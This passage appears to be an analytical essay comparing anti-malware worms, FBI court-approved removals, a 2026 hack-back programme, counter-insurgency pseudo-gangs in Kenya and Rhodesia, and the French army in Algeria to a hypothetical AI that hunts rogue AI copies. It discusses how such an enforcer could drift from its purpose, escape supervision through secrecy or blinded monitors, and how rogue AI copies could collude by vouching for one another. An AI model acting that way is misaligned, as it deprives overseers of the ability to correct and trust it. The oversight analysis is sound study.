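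### Mirai, Hajime and BrickerBot

In 2016 a worm called Mirai took over internet-connected cameras, home routers and similar devices, many of which still had their factory passwords. Its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic until the sites failed. According to F5, the victims that year included the security journalist Brian Krebs, the hosting company OVH, and Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. Mirai's author claimed to have controlled about 380,000 devices at the peak.

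According to Fortune (2016), the same author complained that the number had fallen to about 300,000 after the attack on Krebs because internet providers were "slowly shutting down and cleaning up their act". If the figures are right, providers removed about a fifth of the network without breaking into any devices. Providers run the connections, so they can block an infected device or ask the customer to deal with it.

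Two other programs went after the devices themselves. Hajime got in with Mirai's list of user names and passwords plus two more, according to Goodin, in *Vigilante botnet infects IoT devices before blackhats can hijack them*. It then closed some of the openings that Mirai used, and held the device. Its author explained the project in a message that appeared on infected devices, claiming to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". (A white hat is a hacker with good intentions.)

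Goodin reported that Hajime had infected at least 10,000 devices, and *Hajime Malware Infects Tens of Thousands of IoT Devices* (Goldman, 2017) gave a somewhat higher range. *Analyzing the Propagation of IoT Botnets* warns that the real size of either network was hard to measure with the decoy-based methods researchers then used.

Hajime was harder to remove than Mirai. Mirai's devices received commands from central servers, which authorities could find and shut down. Hajime's devices passed instructions and updates to one another, so there were no central servers to shut down. Hajime also hid its files and running processes, so an owner would have had trouble finding it. Researchers never saw it attack anyone, but its anonymous author could have sent the whole network new instructions at any time, and owners had only the author's word that this wouldn't happen. The fact that Hajime blocked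 other malware didn't prove good intentions either, because Mirai also blocked and killed rival malware to keep sole control of its devices.

BrickerBot destroyed vulnerable devices to keep Mirai and similar worms from using them. It overwrote a device's storage with random data, which left the device permanently useless, or "bricked". Its author, who used the names The Janit0r and The Doctor, claimed 2 million destroyed devices in an April 2017 interview and more than 10 million on retiring that December. Nobody has confirmed either number, and an author who wanted to frighten manufacturers had a reason to exaggerate.

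The author compared the project to chemotherapy, a harsh treatment justified only because the disease is worse. In remarks that Gizmodo reprinted, the author also argued that a shop would immediately withdraw a car or power tool whose safety feature failed nine times out of ten, and that insecure devices should be withdrawn too. The argument has some force, since an insecure camera mainly harms the people it is used to attack, and its owner may never notice. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the device could be reinfected within minutes, while destroying it prevented reinfection.

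But the manufacturer had already been paid. The loss fell on people who had bought a cheap camera and attacked nobody, and on anyone who depended on their connection. Suppose a town has 1,000 vulnerable cameras and Mirai controls 300 of them. Destroying all 1,000 would disable more than three cameras for each copy of Mirai removed.

BrickerBot also comes closer than the others to a hunter losing its restraints during a fight. According to Slashdot's *Developer of BrickerBot Malware Claims He Destroyed Over Two Million Devices*, the developer said he had not originally intended to destroy devices. The program included 84 routines for securing them, and wiping the storage was "Plan B" for devices too badly designed for any routine to protect. This account is self-serving, and no one has checked it. If it is true, the developer accepted more harm because the milder method kept failing, as the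 operators of an AI enforcer might after rogue systems repeatedly escaped.

Slashdot's *Author of BrickerBot Malware Retires, Says He Bricked 10 Million IoT Devices* reports that when the author ended the project, he published its code and a list of outages BrickerBot had caused at internet providers. The code reportedly included at least one way into devices that their makers didn't know about. A government that retired an enforcer AI would have to prevent a similar release of its methods.

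### How closely the hunters resembled their targets

The table compares each hunter with the worm it fought. Speed here means acting without human approval, and stealth means hiding from the machines' owners.

| Trait | Welchia and Blaster | Hajime and Mirai | BrickerBot and Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Same: nobody approved individual infections | Same | Same |
| Stealth | Similar: neither asked or informed owners | Similar or greater: hid its files but displayed a message | Less: a dead device is obvious, though its owner may not know why |
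| Resource seizure | Same until 2004, when Welchia would remove itself | Same: took devices and kept them | Less: mostly destroyed devices instead of using them |
| Collateral damage | Greater on some networks, apparently by accident | Much less: no known attacks | Greater for device owners, less for websites |

None of the hunters waited for human approval, but they differed widely in the other traits. Hajime and BrickerBot both fought Mirai over the same kinds of devices in the same months. Hajime took control of devices and did little damage, while BrickerBot did great damage and kept control of almost nothing. Fighting Mirai can't have required both approaches, so their makers' judgement must account for much of the difference.

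Most of the likeness was also there from the start. The hunters' creators needed to reach machines that belonged to other people, so they copied how the worms already did it. The only evidence that hunting then changed the hunters is BrickerBot's "Plan B" and Welchia's second version. The creators had no lawful power over the machines. A Windows administrator or an internet provider could have done much of the same work without a worm.

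### Removals with a warrant

The FBI has also entered infected computers without asking their owners, but with a judge's permission. In early 2021, several hacking groups broke into Microsoft Exchange email servers and installed web shells, small programs that let them send commands to the servers remotely. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds remained at the end of March.

In April the FBI used the hackers' own web shells to send each server a command to delete the shell, according to the law firm Hunton (2021). Agents identified each shell by its exact location so that the command would delete nothing else, and they kept copies of the shells. The servers' owners had not agreed to this or been told beforehand, as TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports, though the FBI tried to notify them afterwards.

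Like the intruders, the FBI had entered the servers without the owners' permission, kept this secret for a time and used the intruders' own tool. But a court had approved the action in advance and set an end date of 23 April. NetSec.news' *FBI Removes Malicious Web Shells from Hundreds of Corporate Exchange Servers* (2021) reports that this was thought to be the first such approval since a 2016 change to Rule 41, the federal rule on search warrants, made it easier to clean up networks of hijacked computers.

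The command was narrow, and the Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch their servers and expel hackers who had moved deeper into their networks. Welchia, despite its faults, installed the patch. The FBI accepted a less complete repair to reduce the chance of breaking someone's email.

A later operation removed PlugX, malware that a hacking group working for the Chinese government had used to steal information since at least 2014. According to ITPro's *US authorities just purged malware from thousands of devices across the world*, French police and the French security company Sekoia.io had taken control of the server that sent commands to PlugX. They found that they could use it to trigger the malware's built-in self-delete function on infected computers.

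The FBI tested the command before using it. According to the Justice Department, the tests confirmed that it worked, didn't affect the computers' legitimate functions and didn't collect the contents of their files. The FBI then obtained nine warrants, the first in August 2024, and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The last warrant expired on 3 January 2025. Owners learned of the operation through their internet providers. According to The Record, the authorities had been able to delay public disclosure from August until January.

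By the same four measures, the FBI looks much less like its targets than the worms did. A judge approved the action, and the FBI used each computer only to delete the malware on it. The official account lists no damage to bystanders, but it comes from the people who ran the operation. The closest match is stealth, since the FBI hid from the owners for a time. However, it had to tell a court what it was doing, and it eventually tried to tell the owners. The Justice Department (2024) announced that the FBI used a similar court-approved approach in January 2024 against hundreds of small routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked.

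These restraints were workable partly because the targets were slow. PlugX had been around for a decade and wasn't adapting to the FBI's command. A rogue AI lineage with 4,000 copies that doubled every week would have more than 500,000 after seven weeks, and its copies would probably not include a self-delete function. Judges already covered many computers with one order, and they could issue broader warrants in advance. Testing would be harder to speed up, because a command that is safe on one version might not be safe on a modified copy.

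### Private companies and hacking back

American law has long barred private companies from doing what the FBI did. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers and makes no general exception for victims who want to hack back against an attacker. Employees who did so could go to federal prison, as Lawfare notes. Companies can still defend their own systems.

Some politicians want to change this by reviving letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships attack a government's enemies. The United States last issued one in 1815. A 2025 bill aimed at scam operations would have let the president authorise private groups to use "all means reasonably necessary" against their targets abroad, wording that Lawfare found remarkably broad. In July 2026 Senator Mike Lee introduced another bill, which his office promotes in *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers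 to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks* (2026) as a way for "digital privateers" to raid criminals and foreign adversaries.

The White House moved without waiting for Congress. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, it called for incentives for companies to disrupt hostile networks. CyberScoop reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, then said this didn't mean companies running offensive campaigns. But on 12 August President Donald Trump signed a memorandum that directs the government to let approved companies carry out operations against foreign criminal groups. The White House published it as *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). The table compares the memorandum's public text with the PlugX removal.

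| | PlugX removal | 2026 company programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | FBI | Private companies under federal supervision |
| Who approves | A federal court | Two officials, in writing; a court only where other law requires it |
| Permitted action | Delete one kind of malware | Secretly collect information, or disrupt or destroy systems |
| Main safeguard | Testing and a narrow command | Vetting, a duty to stop if an operation exceeds its limits, and a possible bond of at least $1 million |
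| Notice to owners | Through internet providers | No requirement |

The officials may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or that would amount to an armed attack under international law. A company must stop if it finds that it has gone beyond the approved limits. The memorandum's examples of going beyond them all involve Americans, or computers that are in the United States or under American control. They don't include cases such as a clinic in another country whose server a criminal group has hijacked.

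The White House argues that American companies have the scale, speed and capacity to find and disrupt criminals, and that the government has made too little use of them. The point about resources is reasonable, since private companies own most of the internet's infrastructure and often see an attack first. Supporters can also point out that companies in the programme work under government control, unlike the worms' anonymous authors.

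Critics doubt that the control would hold. One Lawfare article argues that private operations would be hard to oversee, provoke retaliation and put civilians at risk. It also notes that Russia, China and Iran already hire private firms for offensive operations. If so, the United States would be adopting its rivals' practice, though the memorandum doesn't give that as a reason. According to Aspen Digital, the memorandum revives the logic of letters of marque but not the letters themselves.

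The law firm Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) raises more practical concerns. The anti-hacking law exempts authorised police and intelligence work, but it is unclear how far that protects a company acting for the government. Foreign courts wouldn't have to respect the American approval. A hosting company might not know that an operation was running through its machines until something broke.

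Legal risk might restrain companies more effectively than the programme's own rules. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Leonard Bailey (2026) expects executives at companies large enough to make a difference to avoid operations with such poorly defined risks. That could leave the work to smaller firms with less to lose. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that in mid-October the government was still arranging the programme's leadership and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies.

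Automation would pose the greatest challenge to the approval rule. The memorandum directs officials to automate parts of the programme where appropriate, and the law firm Crowell warns that AI tools could exceed their approved limits faster than people can supervise them. Officials must approve each operation in writing, but the public text doesn't specify how many computers one operation may cover. If one approval covered ten thousand computers, officials could follow the rule while considering almost none of the break-ins individually.

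## Soldiers disguised as insurgents in Kenya and Rhodesia

In a pseudo operation, a small team of soldiers or police poses as a guerrilla band in territory that the real guerrillas control. The team usually includes guerrillas who have changed sides. *Pseudo Operations and Counterinsurgency* (Cline, 2005) describes how several governments used such teams. Army commanders took a risk in sending them where nobody could supervise them. They had to trust the teams, much as an official who approves thousands of break-ins with one signature has to trust whoever carries them out.

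These teams deliberately copied their opponents' stealth from the first day. They matter here mainly because some of them later also took up habits that the disguise didn't require.

### Why armies copy insurgents

Guerrillas avoid battles they would lose, and they live among people who look like them. Villagers can see a column of soldiers coming, and by the time it arrives the guerrillas have left or hidden their weapons. A disguised team can get close without causing alarm and act at once on what it learns.

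In 1948, the Philippine government used soldiers disguised as insurgents against the Huks, a rebel movement. Four captured guerrillas taught the 47 members of a unit called Force X to talk and behave like Huks. In a later operation, 20 former Huks and three intelligence agents spent three months on the island of Panay passing as a rebel unit. They then invited the island's rebel commanders to a barbecue and killed or captured nearly all of them.

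A well-known statistical study, Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), seems at first to support copying in general. It lists 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. Arreguín-Toft measured strength by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure before comparing the two, because powerful countries have commitments elsewhere. A country with 40 million people and 500,000 soldiers would count as ten times as strong as one with 10 million people and 100,000 soldiers.

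Arreguín-Toft then classed each side's strategy as direct or indirect. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its ability to fight, while an indirect approach aims mainly at the enemy's will to fight. The indirect approach is guerrilla warfare when the weak side uses it and what he calls barbarism when the strong side does. Barbarism is the systematic violation of the laws of war, for example by murdering civilians, torturing prisoners or setting up concentration camps.

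Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but weak sides won 63% of those in which they used opposite approaches. The opposite-approach wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years compared with 2.69. Arreguín-Toft thinks the extra length explains the defeats, because people in a powerful country expect a quick victory and turn against a war that does not end soon.

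He acknowledges that his data can show only a correlation. Neither side chooses its approach at random. A weak side is more likely to choose guerrilla war if it has forests to hide in and villagers who will feed it, and both might help it win whatever the strong side did. The 63% also comes from only 22 wars with opposite approaches, out of the 170 whose approaches he could classify. He counted 14 of the 22 as failures for the strong side, a category that includes stalemates and unfinished wars. Reclassifying three of the 14 as victories for the strong side would make the result even. Some of the classifications are open to doubt, since his text treats the American war in Vietnam as opposite-approach but his appendix lists it as same-approach.

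The study also has little bearing on disguise. In Arreguín-Toft's terms, a strong side matched a guerrilla opponent's approach by abusing civilians, so a disguised team that obeyed the laws of war would not count as indirect. He lists Kenya as a same-approach victory for Britain and leaves out Rhodesia. The finding is therefore closer to an argument for tolerating collateral damage than to one for stealth. Arreguín-Toft rejects that argument where a country wants lasting political control, because he writes that barbarism always backfires in such cases.

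### Pseudo-gangs in Kenya

The Mau Mau rebellion against British rule in Kenya drew most of its fighters from the Kikuyu, the colony's largest ethnic group, who had lost land to European settlers. The government declared an emergency in October 1952. Frank Kitson, a 26-year-old British officer with no training in intelligence, arrived in August 1953 to help find the rebels. Kitson (1960) describes what followed in detail in *Gangs and Counter-gangs*, though he is describing his own success.

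In April 1954 Kitson questioned a captured fighter whom he calls James. The police had recently found an exercise book in which a gang had listed its members. Kitson snapped his fingers, and a clerk whom James hadn't noticed threw Kitson the book from across the room. James took this for magic and talked for more than twelve hours. He then went to work for Kitson, and once took command of a small Mau Mau group and led it into an ambush.

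Partly as a joke, James taught Kitson's seven African assistants the rebels' slang, handshakes and signs. Kitson and his senior field assistant, Eric Holyoak, realised that the men could now pass as a gang. At first they told only a few senior officers, because they expected others to call the idea too dangerous or impossible. The law required them to hand captured fighters to detectives for prosecution, but Kitson's superior arranged a way round this.

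On early patrols, James and two or three others met the real gang while Holyoak waited nearby with the rest. They usually left without attacking, because the rebels would soon have noticed if soldiers arrived after every such visit. They made exceptions for important leaders. Cline writes that when the teams did attack, they generally tried to take prisoners, who could give them information.

Each team needed recent captives, because the rebels' habits kept changing. Kitson called recruiting them "taming". His men first chained a prisoner and fed him little but maize meal. Next they let him wash dishes and dig trenches under guard. Finally they gave him a weapon and trusted him completely. On one of his first patrols, Kitson or Holyoak might lend him a pistol and carry only a sword. The process sometimes took less than a day. Kitson avoided committed believers and preferred men who had joined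 the rebels for adventure.

Besides the chains and the friendship, prisoners had another good reason to cooperate, since Cline reports that the authorities had hanged about 1,000 captured guerrillas by 1956. Even so, very few recruits deserted or betrayed their teams. Kitson relied on the other former rebels to detect anyone who was only pretending to have changed sides, because their lives depended on it. A government that reused captured copies of a rogue AI could not rely on the same check, because the copies might share a hidden aim and vouch for one another.

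Within about a year the original group had grown to around 200 men. Kitson estimated that his teams had probably accounted for more gang members and weapons than any large military operation of the previous six months. It helped that the rebels fought in small bands that had trouble communicating and often couldn't check a stranger's story. In 1956 a team led by a police officer, Ian Henderson, captured Dedan Kimathi, the best-known Mau Mau leader, whom the authorities tried and hanged.

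### What the disguise demanded

To be convincing, a fake gang had to behave like a real one. On a patrol in Thika district, James was posing as a senior Mau Mau officer when he met two drunken rebels. The Mau Mau treated drunkenness as a serious offence, so ignoring it would have made him look like an impostor. He held a trial and had the men whipped and fined. Kitson's unit kept the fines to pay informers and buy supplies, because its official budget was too small. By the measures used for an enforcer AI, keeping the fines was a small seizure of resources.

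The victims of that whipping were armed rebels, but the disguise also deceived villagers. Another intelligence officer, Denis Kearney, went out one night with a few men to test a report that people in one area were sheltering rebels. They knocked on doors, said they were rebels and asked for help. Several families offered it, and the episode helped inspire the pseudo-gangs.

Kitson took this as a sign of how gullible Mau Mau supporters were, but it could also have been a sign of fear. A family that refused to help armed men at night might expect the rebels to punish it, but if it helped, the government might arrest it. In *The Enemy Within*, a history of the Kenyans who sided with the government, Branch (2007) stresses how ambiguous people's allegiances were. Soldiers who treat every offer of food as proof of support will often accuse the wrong people.

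Kitson's colleague Norman Coleman devised a more careful test. At least ten hooded informers sat in a row, each with an intelligence assistant behind him, and were forbidden to talk to one another. Suspects then walked past, and the assistants treated one as identified only if three or four informers picked him out and gave matching details. Kitson had seen an earlier version with three informers and worried that they would simply name their personal enemies.

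Kitson also worried about himself. In 1955 he spent two nights in the forest with his face blackened, posing as a member of a gang. The men sang rebel songs around the fire, and he noticed that he had begun to share the wish to rise up and kill the whites. As he lay awake, he asked himself whether he was starting to think like a terrorist and becoming "callous and ruthless and treacherous". He described these as African characteristics, so prejudice as well as the disguise contributed to his fear. His methods and, for one night, his feelings had become more like the rebels', but he kept his original purpose and was soon back in Nairobi advising headquarters on how to organise more teams.

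The purpose of the teams did change, because their own side decided to change it. As the rebels retreated into the forest, attacking them became more important than gathering intelligence, and Kitson expected the teams to become the main means of killing Mau Mau there. In June 1955 a conference of senior officers put the teams under a central force near Nyeri. Kitson thought this a serious mistake, because a team sent from a central base wouldn't know the local gangs well enough.

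### The Selous Scouts

Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, was a British colony whose white minority government declared independence in 1965 to avoid majority rule. Two black nationalist armies fought the government. ZANLA followed the Chinese model of rural guerrilla war, and ZIPRA fought in a more conventional, Soviet style. Cilliers (1985), in *Counter-insurgency in Rhodesia*, treats 1972 to 1979 as the war's decisive years.

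The Rhodesians took up pseudo operations because their soldiers couldn't get useful intelligence. Army units often had only a corporal as intelligence officer, and commanders filled such posts with people they couldn't use elsewhere. The writer Peter Baxter, quoted by Bulawayo24, says the idea was partly home-grown and partly borrowed from the British campaign in Malaya. If so, the disguise was not a product of the Rhodesian conflict alone.

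In January 1973 two African policemen and four former insurgents formed the first regular team. That November the government asked Ron Reid-Daly, an army major, to build a larger unit, which was named the Selous Scouts. It began with about 120 people, most of them army trackers, and eventually grew to about 1,500. In all, it recruited about 800 captured insurgents.

Reid-Daly's recruiters relied less on harsh treatment than Kitson had. They hid a prisoner's capture from everyone outside the unit, gave him the best medical care they could and sent a former insurgent to his bedside to talk about the hardships of life in the bush. They offered him a lump sum, a soldier's pay and, if possible, a home for his family at the Scouts' base. The prisoner also knew that the government could hang him if he refused.

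ZANLA was easier to penetrate than ZIPRA. Its fighters had no radios and depended on couriers and letters, which the Scouts could intercept. Its loose chain of command also made it hard to check whether an unfamiliar group was genuine. Cline quotes Cilliers's judgement that the Scouts did less well against ZIPRA's more disciplined units.

The best-known measure of the Scouts' success is that 68% of insurgent deaths inside Rhodesia could be attributed to them. Cline takes the figure from Cilliers, and it comes from a 1978 study by Rhodesia's Directorate of Military Intelligence. The Scouts probably didn't do most of this killing themselves. Their original orders were to watch insurgents and avoid killing them, while helicopter-borne troops known as Fireforce attacked the groups they found. The figure also leaves out raids abroad, which Reid-Daly said accounted for most of the casualties the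 unit inflicted itself. The directorate also had an interest in counting the dead as insurgents.

However large their share, the Scouts did not save the government they served, which shows that a force can be very good at finding its targets and still not win the conflict. In April 1980 Zimbabwe became independent under majority rule, with Robert Mugabe as prime minister.

### Secrecy from their own side

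The Scouts hid their real role from most of the Rhodesian army, passing as an ordinary tracking unit for most of their existence. They sent nearly all their intelligence to Special Branch, the police intelligence service, and local army commanders received little of it.

To keep other troops from shooting at a disguised team, the army declared "frozen areas", where soldiers, police and armed staff of government departments had to stay on the main roads, apart from a few groups such as the guards of fortified villages. The danger was real, and one team died in June 1978 because of a mistake over operating boundaries. But a frozen area also removed most of the official witnesses. The equivalent for an enforcer AI would be an order to other security teams to ignore alarms from part of a network while the AI hunted there, which would also make them miss any damage it did.

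Some of what the Scouts did in disguise went well beyond staying hidden. Teams broke local customs so that villagers would blame the insurgents. Others posed as ZANLA to attack ZIPRA, or the reverse, and eventually provoked gunfights between the two. To win the trust of local ZANLA fighters, one team faked an attack on a fortified village whose residents were supposed to be under government protection. The fighters felt so ashamed of their own inaction that they began shelling the village with mortars.

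Reid-Daly's unit also pushed for more raids into neighbouring countries. He wrote that they were good for morale and relieved the tedium of pseudo work at home. By then the soldiers' own preferences were influencing which missions they undertook. Commanders should watch for this kind of drift, even though it falls short of pursuing power for its own sake.

In August 1976, 84 Scouts drove into a ZANLA camp at Nyadzonya in Mozambique, in vehicles painted to look like the Mozambican army's. *History of the Selous Scouts*, published on a website sympathetic to the unit, reports 1,028 "terrorists" killed and 309 wounded. But the United Nations had registered it as a refugee camp. Even by Reid-Daly's account, most of the dead were unarmed guerrillas lined up for a parade. The Scouts' fire also set the camp hospital alight, and the patients burned to death.

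In Cline's view, the raid was a remarkable military success, but the international condemnation almost certainly outweighed it. Rhodesia's intelligence chief, Ken Flower, likewise concluded that the cross-border raids generally did more harm than good. He also complained that the Scouts had given up any pretence of secrecy and become "the glamour boys of the Army". By the later years of the war, the unit was attracting publicity, and its superiors still had trouble supervising it.

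The poisoning is harder to document. Former members of the security forces have described a programme in which Special Branch officers working with the Scouts poisoned clothing, food and drink and passed them to guerrillas through go-betweens. *Fireforce Exposed*, a critical pamphlet from the 1970s, already had a section on chemical warfare. Cline, who rates the Scouts highly, doesn't discuss the subject. No one has a reliable count of the dead, and the officers couldn't control who wore the poisoned clothing or ate the poisoned food.

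Members of the unit were also accused of poaching elephants and smuggling ivory. Army intelligence bugged Reid-Daly's telephone, and in January 1979 he publicly insulted the army's commander over it. A court martial tried him for insubordination, which left the ivory allegations unsettled. Members of the unit could plausibly have had the opportunity to poach, since the rules of a frozen area would have kept armed game wardens out too.

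One way to separate necessary stealth from abuse is to ask whether an operation would have failed if an independent investigator had learned every detail a month later. A meeting with a gang would still have produced its information, and the investigator could have kept the team's identity secret. At Nyadzonya, the painted vehicles got the Scouts through the gate, but the disguise did not require them to fire on unarmed people. Ivory smuggling would have served no military purpose and could have continued only if investigators never found out.

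### Who supervised the teams

The two campaigns gave their teams very different amounts of freedom.

| | Pseudo-gangs in Kenya | Selous Scouts in Rhodesia |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Police and army intelligence officers in each district; a central force from 1955 | The army at first; a combined military headquarters from 1977 |
| Size | About 200 after a year | About 120 at first, later about 1,500 |
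| Main work | Information and prisoners, later killing in the forest | Information, and increasingly raids |
| Where they operated | Inside Kenya | Rhodesia and at least three neighbouring countries |
| Keeping other troops away | Arrangements through district operations rooms | Frozen areas |

In Kenya, the people who ran the teams worked alongside the officials responsible for the same district. Kitson reported to these officials, argued with them and sometimes lost those arguments. In Rhodesia, the combined headquarters took control of the Scouts from the army but had no officer qualified in special forces to oversee them, and its intelligence section at first had only one person. The Scouts had also grown too large for a police service to supervise directly.

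The Kenyan campaign also caused great harm. General George Erskine, who commanded it, wrote in his foreword to Kitson's book that he insisted on rules to protect the innocent, even though they also protected the gangs. But in the forest, the security forces could operate without restriction. Elsewhere, thousands of people died in detention camps and during the forced relocation of villagers. Close supervision of a small team is of limited help if the supervisors themselves accept a great deal of harm.

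### Did disguise spare civilians?

Defenders of pseudo operations can argue that the realistic alternative was much cruder. Erskine wrote that an army achieves nothing lasting by using force unintelligently in all directions, and that it has to know its enemy in detail to deal with the leaders. A commander who doesn't know where a gang is hiding may shell the valley or arrest everyone in it, while a team that knows which hut the gang is sleeping in can leave the rest of the village alone.

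Kitson describes an example of the cruder method from the month he started his teams, and compared with it, a dozen men talking to a gang at night look almost harmless. To break the Mau Mau organisation in Nairobi, the government set out to round up the city's entire African population, slightly more than 100,000 people. It planned to screen about 70,000 Kikuyu and detain around 10,000 of them.

But the government used pseudo-gangs alongside the round-ups, and it used what captives revealed to decide whom to arrest next. In Malaya, the British used disguised teams to find guerrilla camps for bombers to attack. Better information lets a commander use less force, but it can also encourage him to attack more often. Showing that disguise saved lives overall would require an estimate of how many sweeps and bombardments the army called off because of it, which neither Kitson nor Cline offers.

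The defence is most convincing for teams ordered to watch a gang or take prisoners, because those orders gave them a reason to keep people alive. It also depends on commanders not rewarding killing. Early in the Kenyan emergency, the authorities offered £5 to the first small units that killed an insurgent, and afterwards few insurgents reached the authorities alive.

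## The French army in Algeria, from copied doctrine to revolt

The Selous Scouts' superiors struggled to supervise them, but the unit never turned against its government. Part of the French army revolted against its own in 1958 and again in 1961, during the Algerian war. Its officers had tried to defeat an insurgency by organising people the way they believed insurgents did, and some of them ended up running a clandestine terrorist group. This case is the best historical evidence that a long conflict can change a force's purposes as well as its methods, though the revolts have several other possible causes.

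### What Lacheroy saw in Indochina

In February 1951 Charles Lacheroy, a French colonial officer, arrived in Indochina, where France was fighting the communist-led Viet Minh. He soon took command of a sector near Saigon. *Aux origines de la « guerre révolutionnaire »* (Villatoux and Villatoux, 2012) published his later account of how his thinking began. Lacheroy wondered why France hadn't already won, since his predecessors had been able officers. French troops controlled the area by day but not at night. His intelligence officer told him that counting the Viet Minh's regular soldiers meant little, because ordinary villagers cut railway lines and set ambushes when the movement needed them.

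Lacheroy's explanation was that the Viet Minh controlled the population through "parallel hierarchies". One hierarchy grouped people by where they lived, from a few houses up to the province, with someone answerable at each level. The other grouped them by age, sex and occupation, in associations for groups such as young people, women and peasants. Lacheroy compared this to double-entry bookkeeping because each person appeared in both hierarchies. The Communist Party, which included at most a tenth of the population, was a third hierarchy that directed the other two.

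This control was supposed to make propaganda work. According to *A Total War of the Mind* (Finch, 2017), Lacheroy said that you can pour what you like into a glass you are holding firmly, but not into one that shakes. French officers called their own attempts to change people's minds "psychological action".

The Viet Minh were less formidable than this picture suggests. *Vanguards of the Counter-revolution*, a study of the doctrine's links with the far right, notes that communist writings of the time never mention parallel hierarchies. In 1945 the Vietnamese party had only 5,000 members in a country of 23 million. Lacheroy relied heavily on documents captured in the south, where the Viet Minh were weaker, and according to UQAM's *Parallel hierarchies*, French intelligence analysts there had developed the idea before he arrived. He was broadly right about the Viet Minh's plan but exaggerated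 how well it worked. French officers were therefore partly copying an opponent they had imagined. Engineers who overestimated a rogue AI could likewise give an enforcer powers that the rogue never had.

### A doctrine without a peacetime

In 1954 France lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu and, with it, Indochina. That November the National Liberation Front (FLN) began a war for independence in Algeria, which was legally part of France and home to about a million European settlers. Lacheroy, Roger Trinquier, Jacques Hogard and other officers applied what they had learned in Indochina to the new war. Their doctrine became known as *guerre révolutionnaire*, or revolutionary war. Peter Paret's *French Revolutionary Warfare from Indochina to Algeria* (1964) was one of the first book-length studies of it in English.

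The army taught the doctrine at a school in Arzew, near Oran. Chisholm (2018) reports in *Counterinsurgency, Military Education, and the Erosion of Apolitical Professionalism* that the school trained about 7,172 officers. André Bruge, who had spent five years in Viet Minh prison camps, commanded it from 1957. The table compares what French officers believed they had seen in Indochina with what they did in Algeria.

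| Viet Minh practice, as the officers understood it | French version in Algeria |
|---|---|
| Someone answerable for each group of houses | Wardens for blocks of Algiers |
| Political commissars in villages | French-trained commissars in villages, organised in cells |
| Associations for young people | Youth instructors, trained to spread the idea of a "New Algeria" |
| Group discussion and self-criticism for prisoners | The same in detention centres, with quotations from the Quran |
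| Political and military command combined | Junior officers with civil as well as military authority |

Some of the ideas came from elsewhere. Lacheroy's main source on propaganda was a 1939 book about fascism by Sergei Chakhotin, a Russian scientist who had studied under Ivan Pavlov. Antoine Argoud, later one of the rebel colonels, was writing about psychological warfare in 1948, eight years before his first posting to Algeria.

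Some soldiers disliked the resemblance to communism. Students at Arzew objected that a "revolutionary army" sounded Marxist. Paul Bailly, an air force general, warned that psychological action would open the way to political commissars, unaware that the army already had some.

The techniques came with a worldview that proved more dangerous. Hogard wrote that a single communist war had been going on since 1917 and that peace no longer existed. He believed mainland France was already in an early phase of this war, and cited strikes from 1947, about ten years earlier, as evidence. Many of the theorists treated the FLN as a tool of Moscow, although it was mainly a nationalist movement. They took any lack of evidence for a communist plot as a sign that the communists were hiding it well.

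Hogard also argued that negotiating with revolutionaries sped up their victory. An officer who believed this could not easily accept an order to stop fighting, because the order would look like the enemy's work. Paret warned in 1959 that if the French army really were a revolutionary force, its first step under its own doctrine would be to conquer its home base, France.

### The Battle of Algiers

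Parliament gave the government special powers over Algeria in March 1956, including the power to take "any exceptional measure" to restore order (Grau, 2016, *From Counter-Insurgents to Right Wing Terrorists*). In January 1957, after FLN bombings in Algiers, the civil authorities handed police powers in the city to General Jacques Massu and his paratroopers. According to *Battle of Algiers (1956–1957)*, soldiers could close off areas, put anyone they considered dangerous under house arrest, and regulate public meetings and bars. Many officers later said they also had verbal permission to torture and kill.

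Massu's men set up posts at 200 sensitive points and sent out 180 six-man patrols every day. Trinquier then divided the city into districts, blocks and buildings and made a resident responsible for each, so that soldiers could ask that person about a stranger or a missing tenant. This system resembled the territorial half of Lacheroy's parallel hierarchies. Later in the year, Colonel Yves Godard relied more on infiltration, using FLN members who had changed sides, much as the British had used captured rebels in Kenya.

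By October the army had broken the FLN's network in the city. Torture was part of the army's method, and Trinquier defended it openly. He argued that whoever uses force without pity has the advantage over an opponent who holds back, which is the plainest form of the argument for removing an enforcer's restraints. Massu defended torture too, so Chisholm treats it as an outgrowth of the doctrine rather than a loss of discipline among frustrated soldiers.

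Paul Teitgen, the senior civil servant in charge of the police in Algiers, tried to stop it. He had been in the French Resistance, and the Gestapo had tortured him, according to *Paul Teitgen et la torture pendant la guerre d'Algérie*. He resigned in protest on 24 March 1957, though his superiors kept him in his post until the autumn.

Teitgen subtracted the people whom the army had released or still held from the number arrested, and calculated that 3,024 had disappeared. The figure remains disputed. His method counts people whose release went unrecorded, but misses those whom soldiers killed without recording an arrest. Other estimates of the killed and missing go as low as 1,000, or more than three a day over the nine months of the battle. One of the missing was Maurice Audin, a 25-year-old mathematician and communist whom soldiers arrested in June 1957, as *Who killed Maurice Audin?*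 in the London Review of Books recounts.

Teitgen could make his estimate only because a civilian office kept its own records of arrests. An auditor could check an enforcer AI the same way, by subtracting the machines it had released from those it had entered, but only if someone other than the enforcer also kept a list.

### From Algiers to the mainland

The army had promised Muslims who sided with France that it would never leave. In May 1958 Pierre Pflimlin, who had spoken of negotiating with the FLN, was about to become prime minister. On 13 May settlers stormed the government headquarters in Algiers. Army officers joined them in "committees of public safety" that took over the government of Algeria, and their supporters seized Corsica. General Raoul Salan, the commander in Algeria, called for Charles de Gaulle to return to power, while paratroopers prepared to land on the mainland. De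 Gaulle took office on 1 June, and the Fourth Republic soon ended.

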